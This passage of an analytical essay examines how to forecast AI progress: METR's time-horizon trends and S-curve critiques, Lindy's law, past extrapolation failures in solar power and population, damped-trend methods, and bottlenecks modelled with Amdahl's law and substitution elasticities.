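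These figures make sense only in squared minutes, so the single logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. But the comparison was uneven in two ways, both of which the paper acknowledges. Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the same 15 points they had used to fit it, so a curve that bends to fit noise gets a lower error. They also chose the single logistic curve to minimise this error, whereas METR's exponential minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

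Fitting a curve in minutes rather than logarithms gives far more weight to models with long horizons. Suppose a curve misses every model's horizon by 10%. The miss is almost 14 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, and 24 seconds for GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes. When the fit squares these misses, GPT-5's counts nearly 1,200 times as much as GPT-4's and about 17 million times as much as GPT-2's. In logarithms, all three count equally. The years before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, and the curve follows the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in a roughly straight line.

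A logarithmic scale suits these data better, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. An error of half an hour is normal for Opus 4.5 but would be absurd for GPT-2. The last few points were also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their aim with the curve was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps that disclaimer but has a much blunter subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

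### What the next models showed

There was already evidence against the implied four-hour ceiling when the paper appeared. METR had published its measurement of Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Opus 4.5 is not among the paper's 15 models. On 20 February, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The interval around that estimate is very wide, but even its lower bound, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The raw results also make a four-hour limit hard to defend. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

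The version with separate curves for base models and reasoning predicted no plateau before the summer, but it was also soon too low. It tracked METR's old seven-month doubling time until July 2026, and extending that trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of roughly seven hours by then. Opus 4.6 had passed that in February, so METR's exponential was too low as well. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was also too low; by March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours.

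METR then ran out of long tasks, and in May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. Its doubling time of about 3.6 months is roughly half the one in METR's original paper. The predicted plateau has not appeared on work that a program can grade.

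Evidence from real work is less favourable to the exponential. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not be evidence of a slowdown, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, it will be a serious problem for anyone who applies METR's growth rate to ordinary jobs. Four months of data from one company are not enough to distinguish a bend in the curve from a slower exponential or a temporary slowdown.

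METR gives two reasons for not fitting logistic curves. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in them produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is stronger, but if the data can't locate a ceiling, they also can't show that it is far away. Kwa and colleagues' distant inflection point therefore deserves no more trust than the one in June 2025. Nguyen and Fithian observe that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential trend isn't built into the method. But the trend doesn't explain what sustains the growth, and that explanation would most help in judging whether the growth will continue.

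### A mechanism, or a default

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the S-curve objection in May 2026, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects to forecasters who place the end at the time of their forecast, as they have repeatedly done with solar power and birth rates. He argues that anyone who expects AI to level off before some frightening point should explain what will stop it or, failing that, why the trend should end sooner than trends of its age usually do.

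*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, offers an explanation of the first kind. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of spending on computing. While that share is small, a company can multiply it quickly without a larger budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The forecast gives a cause and a date, so it can be tested. METR's latest figures show no slowdown so far, so if the forecast is right, growth should slow in 2027.

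It also predicts a slower exponential with no ceiling. The same would probably happen if computing power stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. Algorithms might improve more slowly, though, because researchers need computers to test new ones. A slowdown of that size would delay a crossing point considerably but wouldn't rule it out.

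For people who have no explanation, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the best-known version of the argument in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing made his visit special, so the visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's life.

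The rule follows from that assumption in a few lines. Let a trend be $a$ years old, and let $L$ be its total lifetime. If today is equally likely to be any point in that lifetime, then $a/L$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least $y$ more years if $L$ is at least $a+y$, which is the same as $a/L$ being at most $a/(a+y)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{at least } y \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+y}.$$

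Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. It would then have a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years, a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending sooner, and a one-half chance of lasting at least another seven.

The median is thus seven more years. Alexander writes that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has, but the average under this formula is infinite because of the small chance that the process lasts enormously long. The formula belongs to the Pareto family, in which the chance of surviving $y$ more years is $\left(\frac{a}{a+y}\right)^k$ with exponent $k$. Setting $k=2$ makes the average seven more years, but it cuts the median to 2.9 and raises the chance that the process ends within two years to 40%. Alexander names the Pareto assumption and admits to not knowing what it would mean for AI.

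Even with $k=1$, the rule gives a very wide 90% range for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend, from about four months to 133 years.

Applied to a rate-mismatch argument, the formula gives a rough probability for the persistence premise. If the crossing point is 3.7 years away, as in the worked example, a seven-year-old trend has a 65% chance of lasting that long. That is high enough to take the warning seriously, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that the argument fails on this premise, before considering the other four.

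### What starts the clock

The obvious weakness is the choice of start date. Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and other choices give very different answers.

| What counts as the trend | Age in May 2026 | Median time left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in training computation, since 2010 | 16 years | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's era, since 2019 | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
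| METR's horizons since GPT-2, counted in doublings | 14.4 doublings | 4.3 years | 32% |
| Reasoning models, since September 2024 | 20 months | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander's own wording arguably favours the bottom row. He writes that the median wait until a trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. The speed-up that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived is surely a change of shape. The wait would then be counted from 2024, making another change within two years slightly more likely than not. The rule doesn't predict the direction of that change, though, and the last one was an acceleration.

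The argument doesn't specify whether to measure a trend's age in years or in doublings, and the row in doublings shows that the choice matters. From GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon doubled about 14.4 times. If the trend has as many doublings left as it has already had, then at 3.6 months each it will last a little over four more years, rather than seven. For a trend that has sped up, counting in years is the bolder assumption, because future years would have to contain more doublings than past years did on average.

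Lindy's law may not apply to trends. It fails for people, since a woman of 90 is not likely to reach 180. Human bodies wear out on a known schedule, and a trend that depends on a finite resource may be more like a body than like the Berlin Wall. The assumption that today is a random moment in a trend's life is also doubtful. Analysts start arguing about how long a trend will last when it has become spectacular, and if trends tend to be most spectacular late in life, the rule overestimates how much longer they will last.

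Forecasters also know something about AI. At the rate O'Neill and colleagues report for 2010 to 2024, seven more years of growth would multiply the computing power used to train a leading model by at least 16,000. People can investigate whether anyone could build or pay for that by studying factories and power stations. Alexander agrees that such knowledge should come first, and reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect the current pace to be sustainable for another few years. The default is meant for readers who distrust those forecasters.

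Used that way, it is a good check on unsupported claims that a rising curve must be about to flatten. It is weak support for a prediction that needs the curve to keep rising for a decade, because the chance of that is about 41% on Alexander's figures.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A technology's performance can keep growing exponentially even though every technique behind it levels off. Suppose each technique multiplies performance by ten over three years and then stops improving it, just as the next one starts. Performance then rises tenfold every three years for as long as new techniques keep coming, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a nearly straight line with slight waves. This requires new techniques to arrive regularly and each to multiply performance by a similar factor, so later techniques must add far more in absolute terms than earlier ones did.

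Ge and colleagues' formula multiplies the contribution of base models by a reasoning factor, $1 + \gamma_2 r$, which starts at 1, where it has no effect, then rises and levels off. Another breakthrough would add another factor. They suggest that growth looked steady because reasoning began to drive it just as base models were slowing down, and they read METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will keep arriving.

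Their paper also proves a theorem about such products, but the proof uses a simplified formula that behaves differently. It leaves out the 1 and multiplies $k$ plain logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. All $k$ components grow from the outset, and each levels off as it passes its inflection point. With four components, the growth rate of the product falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally zero, so progress slows for a long time before it stops. Time horizons have instead grown faster, with METR's doubling time shrinking from seven months to under four, so the theorem describes their growth so far poorly.

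Alexander's example of stacked curves is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. An engineer who fitted an S-curve to the propeller years could have found the true ceiling for propellers and still badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become. The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. Anyone who extrapolated the whole series at that point would have overestimated later speeds. To foresee the plateau, they would have needed to look beyond the speeds to the physics of the engines and what governments and airlines were willing to buy.

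## How simple extrapolations have performed

Forecasters have predicted that trends would level off when they kept rising, and have extended trends that were about to turn. Both mistakes have made some forecasts wrong by a factor of ten or more. We can't tell from famous blunders which mistake is more common. That requires tests on large sets of trends, which researchers have run on technology costs and business statistics.

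### Solar power and birth rates

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, predicted 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that mark in 2016 and had 1,419 GW by 2023, according to The Economist's *What makes solar energy revolutionary is the rate of growth* (2024). Greenpeace's forecast was also too low, even though critics had accused the group of zealotry.

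| | Capacity | Yearly growth from 2009 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA forecast for 2030 | 244 GW | 12% | 6.2 years |
| Greenpeace forecast for 2030 | 921 GW | 19% | 3.9 years |
| Actual figure for 2023 | 1,419 GW | 34% | 2.4 years |

The IEA kept making the same mistake. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how each outlook started from the latest figures and then projected roughly constant yearly installations. Constant yearly installations make total capacity grow linearly, so each outlook in effect placed the inflection point in the year it was published.

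The IEA's reasoning, set out in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, was that government policy drove installations, and that the combined goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Stronger action on climate and air pollution would raise that to about 120 GW. In 2024 the world was on course to install 593 GW, which, according to Canary Media's *Chart* (2024), was 200 GW more than the IEA had predicted at the start of that year.

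The IEA did name a mechanism, but it left out the feedback. Subsidies created demand, growing production made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels created more demand. Government targets account for only the first of these steps. The IEA presents many of these figures as scenarios showing where stated policies would lead. That is a fair defence of the agency, but it doesn't excuse anyone who used the figures as forecasts.

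Its 2025 outlook includes another scenario in which yearly additions stall, this time at about the 2024 level, largely because so much solar power is difficult to integrate, pv magazine reports. The earlier errors are a reason to examine the claim about integration closely, but the scenario could still turn out to be correct.

Price forecasts allow a direct comparison with simple extrapolation. pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023) describes a study of almost 3,000 forecasts of solar panel prices for 2010 to 2020. On average they had prices falling 2.6% a year, and the most ambitious had 6%. Prices actually fell 15% a year. The long-run rate of decline since 1980 was about 10% a year, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* Over ten years, the average forecast implies a total fall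 of 23%, the boldest forecast 46%, and the long-run rate about 65%. The true fall was 80%. Simply extending the old trend would have beaten every analyst in the study and still been too cautious. (The 10% figure includes data up to 2013, which flatters the extrapolation slightly.)

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts United Nations birth-rate projections in the same category. Alexander writes that birth rates kept falling in country after country while the UN kept predicting that they would level off. In South Korea, the extreme case, the rate was 1.24 children per woman in 2015, and the UN's central projection had it slowly recovering. By 2023 it was 0.72. The UN's method assumes that very low birth rates eventually rise again, as they had in some European countries, but nothing in South Korea's own figures supported that assumption. South Korea's rate has since risen a little,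 so the projected recovery may have begun, though years late and from a much lower level.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. That median was also too low. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

Cotra's forecast assumed steady exponential growth but took the growth rate from the wrong period. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 gives 16 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra had been using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised that to 24 in case progress had sped up. The doubling time since 2024, 118 days, gives 43 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile, and the 2025 pace alone gives 54. Cotra concluded that extrapolating from only the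 previous year would probably have worked better than using the previous seven.

If the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November held from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, the horizon would be a little over 60 hours by then.

Other AI forecasts have been too high. Naam checked *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI progress keeps accelerating, against figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. Different ways of measuring task length probably explain some of the gap, but hardly a factor of 100. So a forecaster can underestimate AI's progress on METR's tests and overestimate its progress in offices in the same year.

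### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal Science published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate. More people can form larger coalitions against nature, so the growth rate should rise with the population $N$:

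$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}.$$

This is hyperbolic growth, with $t_0$ as the date at which the formula reaches infinity. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The typical deviation from the data was only 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates.

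| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, the population forecast looked too low. Umpleby's 1987 article in Science was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the data against the forecast curve and finds that the two diverge around 2000.

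The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires growth of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was 1.5% a year in 1960 and 1.9% by 1975. Actual growth peaked at more than 2% in the 1960s, then fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s. By 1987 the required rate was 2.5%, but actual growth was about 1.8%. The population stayed above the formula's prediction for two more decades only because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s. Anyone checking a forecast of accelerating growth should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

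The formula failed mainly because birth rates fell, as the Albanian fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) note. For most of history, better technology had allowed more people to survive, and more people had produced better technology. This feedback ended when richer and better-educated parents chose to have fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula's lack of a resource limit, but that doesn't fit the history well, because people were living longer and eating better while population growth slowed.

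Von Foerster and colleagues defended their confidence by saying that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but the forecast covered more doublings than the record it was based on. On their curve, population doubles about five times between the year 0 and 1958, then six more times by the start of 2026.

The article, which was partly a provocation, predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" and recommended population control. A more sober UN projection from 1958 had assumed that birth rates would fall, and its figure of about 6.3 billion people for 2000 was within a few per cent of the truth. Expecting the trend to level off worked well for world population, although the same approach failed for South Korea.

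### Technology costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested extrapolation on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date, then checking it against what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, predicted best of the six formulas they tried. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, predicted almost as well. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

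Of the two leading laws, Moore's ties progress to time and Wright's ties it to cumulative production, so only Wright's implies that a fall in investment would slow the trend. The data can't show which is right, because production of nearly every technology in the sample grew roughly exponentially, and in that case the laws give the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is weak evidence for either.

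Farmer and Lafond concentrated on Moore's law and asked how forecast errors grow with distance. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year brings the average change plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, one takes the average of the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it from the latest cost. The expected squared error, in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is

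$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the accumulation of new shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend, which causes an error that grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks and so dominates long forecasts. With $m=5$, the typical error is five times as large after ten years as after one, and nine times as large after 20.

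They then made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but were about twice as large as this formula gives, because shocks in neighbouring years tend to be in the same direction. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias towards too much or too little progress. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

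That is better than the solar and population examples might suggest, but the errors are large. In 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents per watt. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a median forecast of 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.13. One standard deviation equals about ten years of progress at the trend rate. A forecast can therefore get the direction and average speed right and still miss the date of a crossing by a decade.

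Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Across the 53 technologies, a typical yearly shock equaled roughly three-quarters of a year's progress, or more for those that improved slowly. If AI behaved the same way, the first section's forecast of a crossing in 3.7 years would have a standard error of nearly two years, even if we knew the underlying growth rate exactly.

Farmer and Lafond's results conflict with Cotra's lesson about recent data. When they varied $m$ from 4 to 16 years, the longest window gave the best forecasts. A longer window averages out more noise but is slower to reflect a real change of pace. Noise was evidently the bigger problem for technology costs, but AI progress had sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, and recent data gave better forecasts there. One good result in one year is weak evidence for always preferring the latest trend, especially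 since it is also the noisiest.

### Letting the trend fade

A damped trend is a compromise between extending a trend and flattening it at once. The forecast keeps the trend's direction but shrinks each further step by a factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1. If the trend is currently adding $b$ per period, the forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{h} = y_0 + b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h).$$

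With $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast can never rise by more than nine times the current step, however far ahead one looks.

Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the damped-trend method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). They tested it on the 1,001 series from the first large forecasting competition run by the statistician Spyros Makridakis, and found that it improved on straight-line trends, especially for forecasts further ahead. The fourth Makridakis competition, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business, economics and demography. The average percentage error was higher for an undamped trend (13.8) than for a forecast with no trend (13.1), and a damped trend had the lowest of the three (12.7).

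The differences are small, and the competition's forecasts of annual data extended at most six years ahead. Its trends were mostly straight lines through slow-moving quantities like sales. In Farmer and Lafond's data, undamped exponential trends showed no clear bias for 11 years, so damping would not obviously have helped. Damping is therefore a less certain default for a fast-improving technology than for ordinary statistics, where it is well tested.

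Even mild damping greatly changes the result of a rate-mismatch argument. In the worked example, the threat doubles twice a year and overtakes the response after 3.7 years. If the number of doublings per year falls by 10% each year, including the first, the crossing moves to 5.3 years. If it falls by 20% each year, the threat's growth levels off at eight doublings in total, and it never catches up with the response. A few years of data could hardly distinguish these cases.

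### People underestimate exponentials

Psychologists have good evidence for the straight-line habit that Kurzweil described, which they call exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series such as a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Often, two-thirds of the subjects gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience of growth processes helped.

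The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study the bias outside the laboratory. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) surveyed Americans in March 2020, when infections were multiplying rapidly, and found that respondents perceived the growth as roughly linear. In two further experiments, warning people about the bias raised their estimates and their support for social distancing. This is more encouraging than Wagenaar and Sagaria's result, perhaps because the subject was so familiar.

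The wording of a question also affects how well people extrapolate exponential growth. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) asked subjects about an outbreak of about 1,000 cases that would double every three days, or every eight if people took precautions. After 30 days there would be about a million cases without precautions and 13,000 with them. Most subjects drastically underestimated how many cases the precautions would avoid. When asked instead how long the precautions would delay the outbreak from reaching a million cases, the median subject correctly answered 50 days. Describing growth in doubling times instead of percentages also reduced the error.

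People can avoid this bias by doing the calculation, which takes a minute with a spreadsheet. But these experiments can't show that any real quantity grows exponentially, because the researchers chose exponential series and told the subjects what to assume. Someone who correctly answered "a million" would have been wrong about many real outbreaks in 2020, because infections slowed within weeks as people stayed at home. The bias also doesn't explain the forecasting failures above. The IEA could do the calculations, but made wrong assumptions about policy. Cotra's mental arithmetic gave slightly more than the exact figure for the growth rate she used, but her error came from the rate she chose. Pointing out exponential growth bias therefore doesn't answer a sceptic who has done the calculation and doubts the growth rate.

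### Which forecasts people remember

The solar power and 1960 doomsday forecasts are famous because their errors were enormous. Forecasts that were 20% out are rarely retold, so counting well-known cases can't show how often trends bend. People can also choose cases that favour their own side. In every failure on Alexander's list, forecasters predicted too early that a trend would bend. One could list equally embarrassing failures of the opposite kind, starting with nuclear power, whose costs in the United States were about three times the forecasts for several decades. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions, as they were too high on almost every AI benchmark and too low on the AI companies' revenue.

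Selection also affects which trends people extrapolate. Out of a hundred noisy series, the steepest will usually combine fast underlying growth with good luck. That luck is unlikely to continue at the same level, so growth will tend to slow even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. For this reason alone, a forecast based on a chart that became famous for its steepness should assume somewhat slower growth than the chart shows.

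The systematic studies reduce these problems but don't remove them. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall over the whole period, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the start would not have known which 13 to drop, though Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results aren't sensitive to such omissions. Many of the remaining series cover chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so the test missed the effect of the 1973 oil shock on those costs. More recently, extrapolation has also underestimated progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison covering six energy technologies, whose costs fell faster than either expert judgement or extrapolation had predicted.

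The cleanest check is to score every forecast in a set published before the outcomes were known. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined MIT Technology Review's predictions of breakthrough technologies and judged them poor. The magazine had relied on what looked scientifically promising. The paper suggests looking instead for components that are already improving rapidly, which is closer to trend extrapolation.

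Such a check is barely possible yet for AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that too few forecasts had resolved to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. Expert views are also unstable. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

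## Bottlenecks: when one fast input does not speed up the whole

A forecast can be exactly right about an AI trend and still be wrong about the harm. The relevance premise requires that the measured gap causes the harm, but the fast quantity is usually one input among several. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person doesn't make a software company a hundred times faster, because someone still has to find out what customers want and persuade them to pay. The slowest necessary input is the bottleneck, and it limits what the company gains from speeding up the rest.

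### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines that divide a calculation among many processors. Suppose a job takes one day, and a new tool makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster. The rest of the work still takes $1-p$ of a day and the faster part now takes $p/s$, so

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If a process takes one day and half of it is made ten times faster, the whole takes 0.55 of a day, only 1.8 times faster than before. If 90% of it becomes instantaneous, the other tenth still takes a tenth of a day, so the whole runs ten times faster, which is the most that speeding up that 90% can achieve.

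Amdahl's law also turns exponential growth into logistic growth. If the tool's speed grows as $s = e^{rt}$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p\,e^{-rt}} = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-m)}}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the logistic curve from the first section, with a ceiling set by the share of the work that the tool doesn't speed up. With $p$ at 90%, the ceiling is a tenfold speed-up, and the curve stops steepening when the tool is nine times faster and the whole job is five times faster. A tool that doubles in speed every year reaches that point in 3.2 years. So AI's coding speed could keep growing exponentially while the output of software companies levelled off. We can estimate this ceiling before the curve bends, because it depends on how people spend their time now.

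### How well inputs substitute for each other

Amdahl's law assumes that extra speed in one part of a job can't make up for slowness in another. Economists treat this as a matter of degree. Let $A$ be the work that AI does and $H$ everything else, such as human judgement and laboratory time. A standard formula for output is

$$Y = \left(aA^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

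Here $a$ is the weight on AI's work, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how output changes when both inputs start at 1 with equal weight and only AI's work increases.

| How well the inputs substitute | $\sigma$ | Output if AI's work grows 10-fold | Output if it grows 1,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
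| Perfectly | infinite | 5.5 | about 500 | none |
| Moderately (the "Cobb–Douglas" case) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, exponential growth in AI's work still makes output grow exponentially, though at half the rate, so a rate-mismatch argument still holds but the crossing point comes later. Output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1, and the argument then holds only if that ceiling is above the level at which harm begins.

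*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, machines take over one task after another. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, the automated ones become cheap and people spend a growing share of their money on the rest, so the tasks that improve slowly come to determine the growth rate. Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". A factory with superb machines produces little if its electricity keeps failing. Better machines won't help, but repairing the power supply may raise output enormously. Years of impressive technology can therefore have little effect on an economy with weak links, which then grows quickly once someone fixes the last one.

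Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs. It probably depends on how long people have to adjust, since a company that can't replace its testing department this month may be able to in five years.

### Why a bottleneck may not hold

Amdahl's limit on the overall speedup is fixed only if the slow share of the work is fixed. If AI takes over half of the remaining slow work each year, a slow share of 10% falls to 5% and then 2.5%, and the maximum speedup rises from 10x to 20x and then 40x. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady exponential growth even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

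Faster automation can produce something more extreme. In the second section's imaginary firm, the share of work within AI's reach rose by 25 percentage points a year. If AI did that work instantly, the firm's speed-up after $t$ years would be

$$\frac{1}{1 - t/4} = \frac{4}{4-t},$$

which is hyperbolic growth, reaching infinity in the fourth year. The infinity isn't credible, because the last few per cent will include the hardest tasks and those that laws or customers reserve for people. But after three years this firm would be only four times faster. Anyone who looked at it then and concluded that bottlenecks had tamed AI could be badly surprised a year later.

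Bottlenecks also attract investment, because once the automated tasks take almost no time, doubling the speed of the remaining ones nearly doubles the speed of the whole. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect cognitive tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

People can also reorganise the work. In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 from a computer with 1,024 processors, which looked almost impossible under Amdahl's law. Gustafson's team had given the machine larger problems, and the slow part of the calculation hardly grew with their size. Companies with fast AI may likewise change what they produce. A drug company that can run only a few experiments might use AI to simulate thousands more and choose the best candidates.

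Even when a bottleneck limits a speed-up, the speed-up that remains may be large. If research ran ten times faster, a parliament that takes three years to pass a law would face thirty years' worth of change before the law passed. A twofold speed-up matters too. In the first section's worked example, halving the threat's doubling time from 12 months to six brought the crossing point forward from 8.0 years to 3.7.

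### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies now use AI to build better AI, and they have started to publish figures on how much this helps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports rapid growth in the inputs to research. Until June, AI agents in the company's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were writing code faster, and the number of experiments per experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

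If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a researcher's, these figures would imply that research had sped up about fourfold. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of code and experiments. It argued that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It added that computing power for experiments may also matter more as other constraints ease. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

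Some bottlenecks had already eased. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell because coding agents had become good at troubleshooting. One team ended its sessions.

OpenAI's account gives good reasons to expect bottlenecks but doesn't estimate their size, because it doesn't measure overall progress. It also can't show how much of the increase in experiments came from agents, because OpenAI's computing power grew too.

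To estimate the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence included Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier progress on that index was roughly a straight line, so "twice as fast" means the line became about twice as steep.

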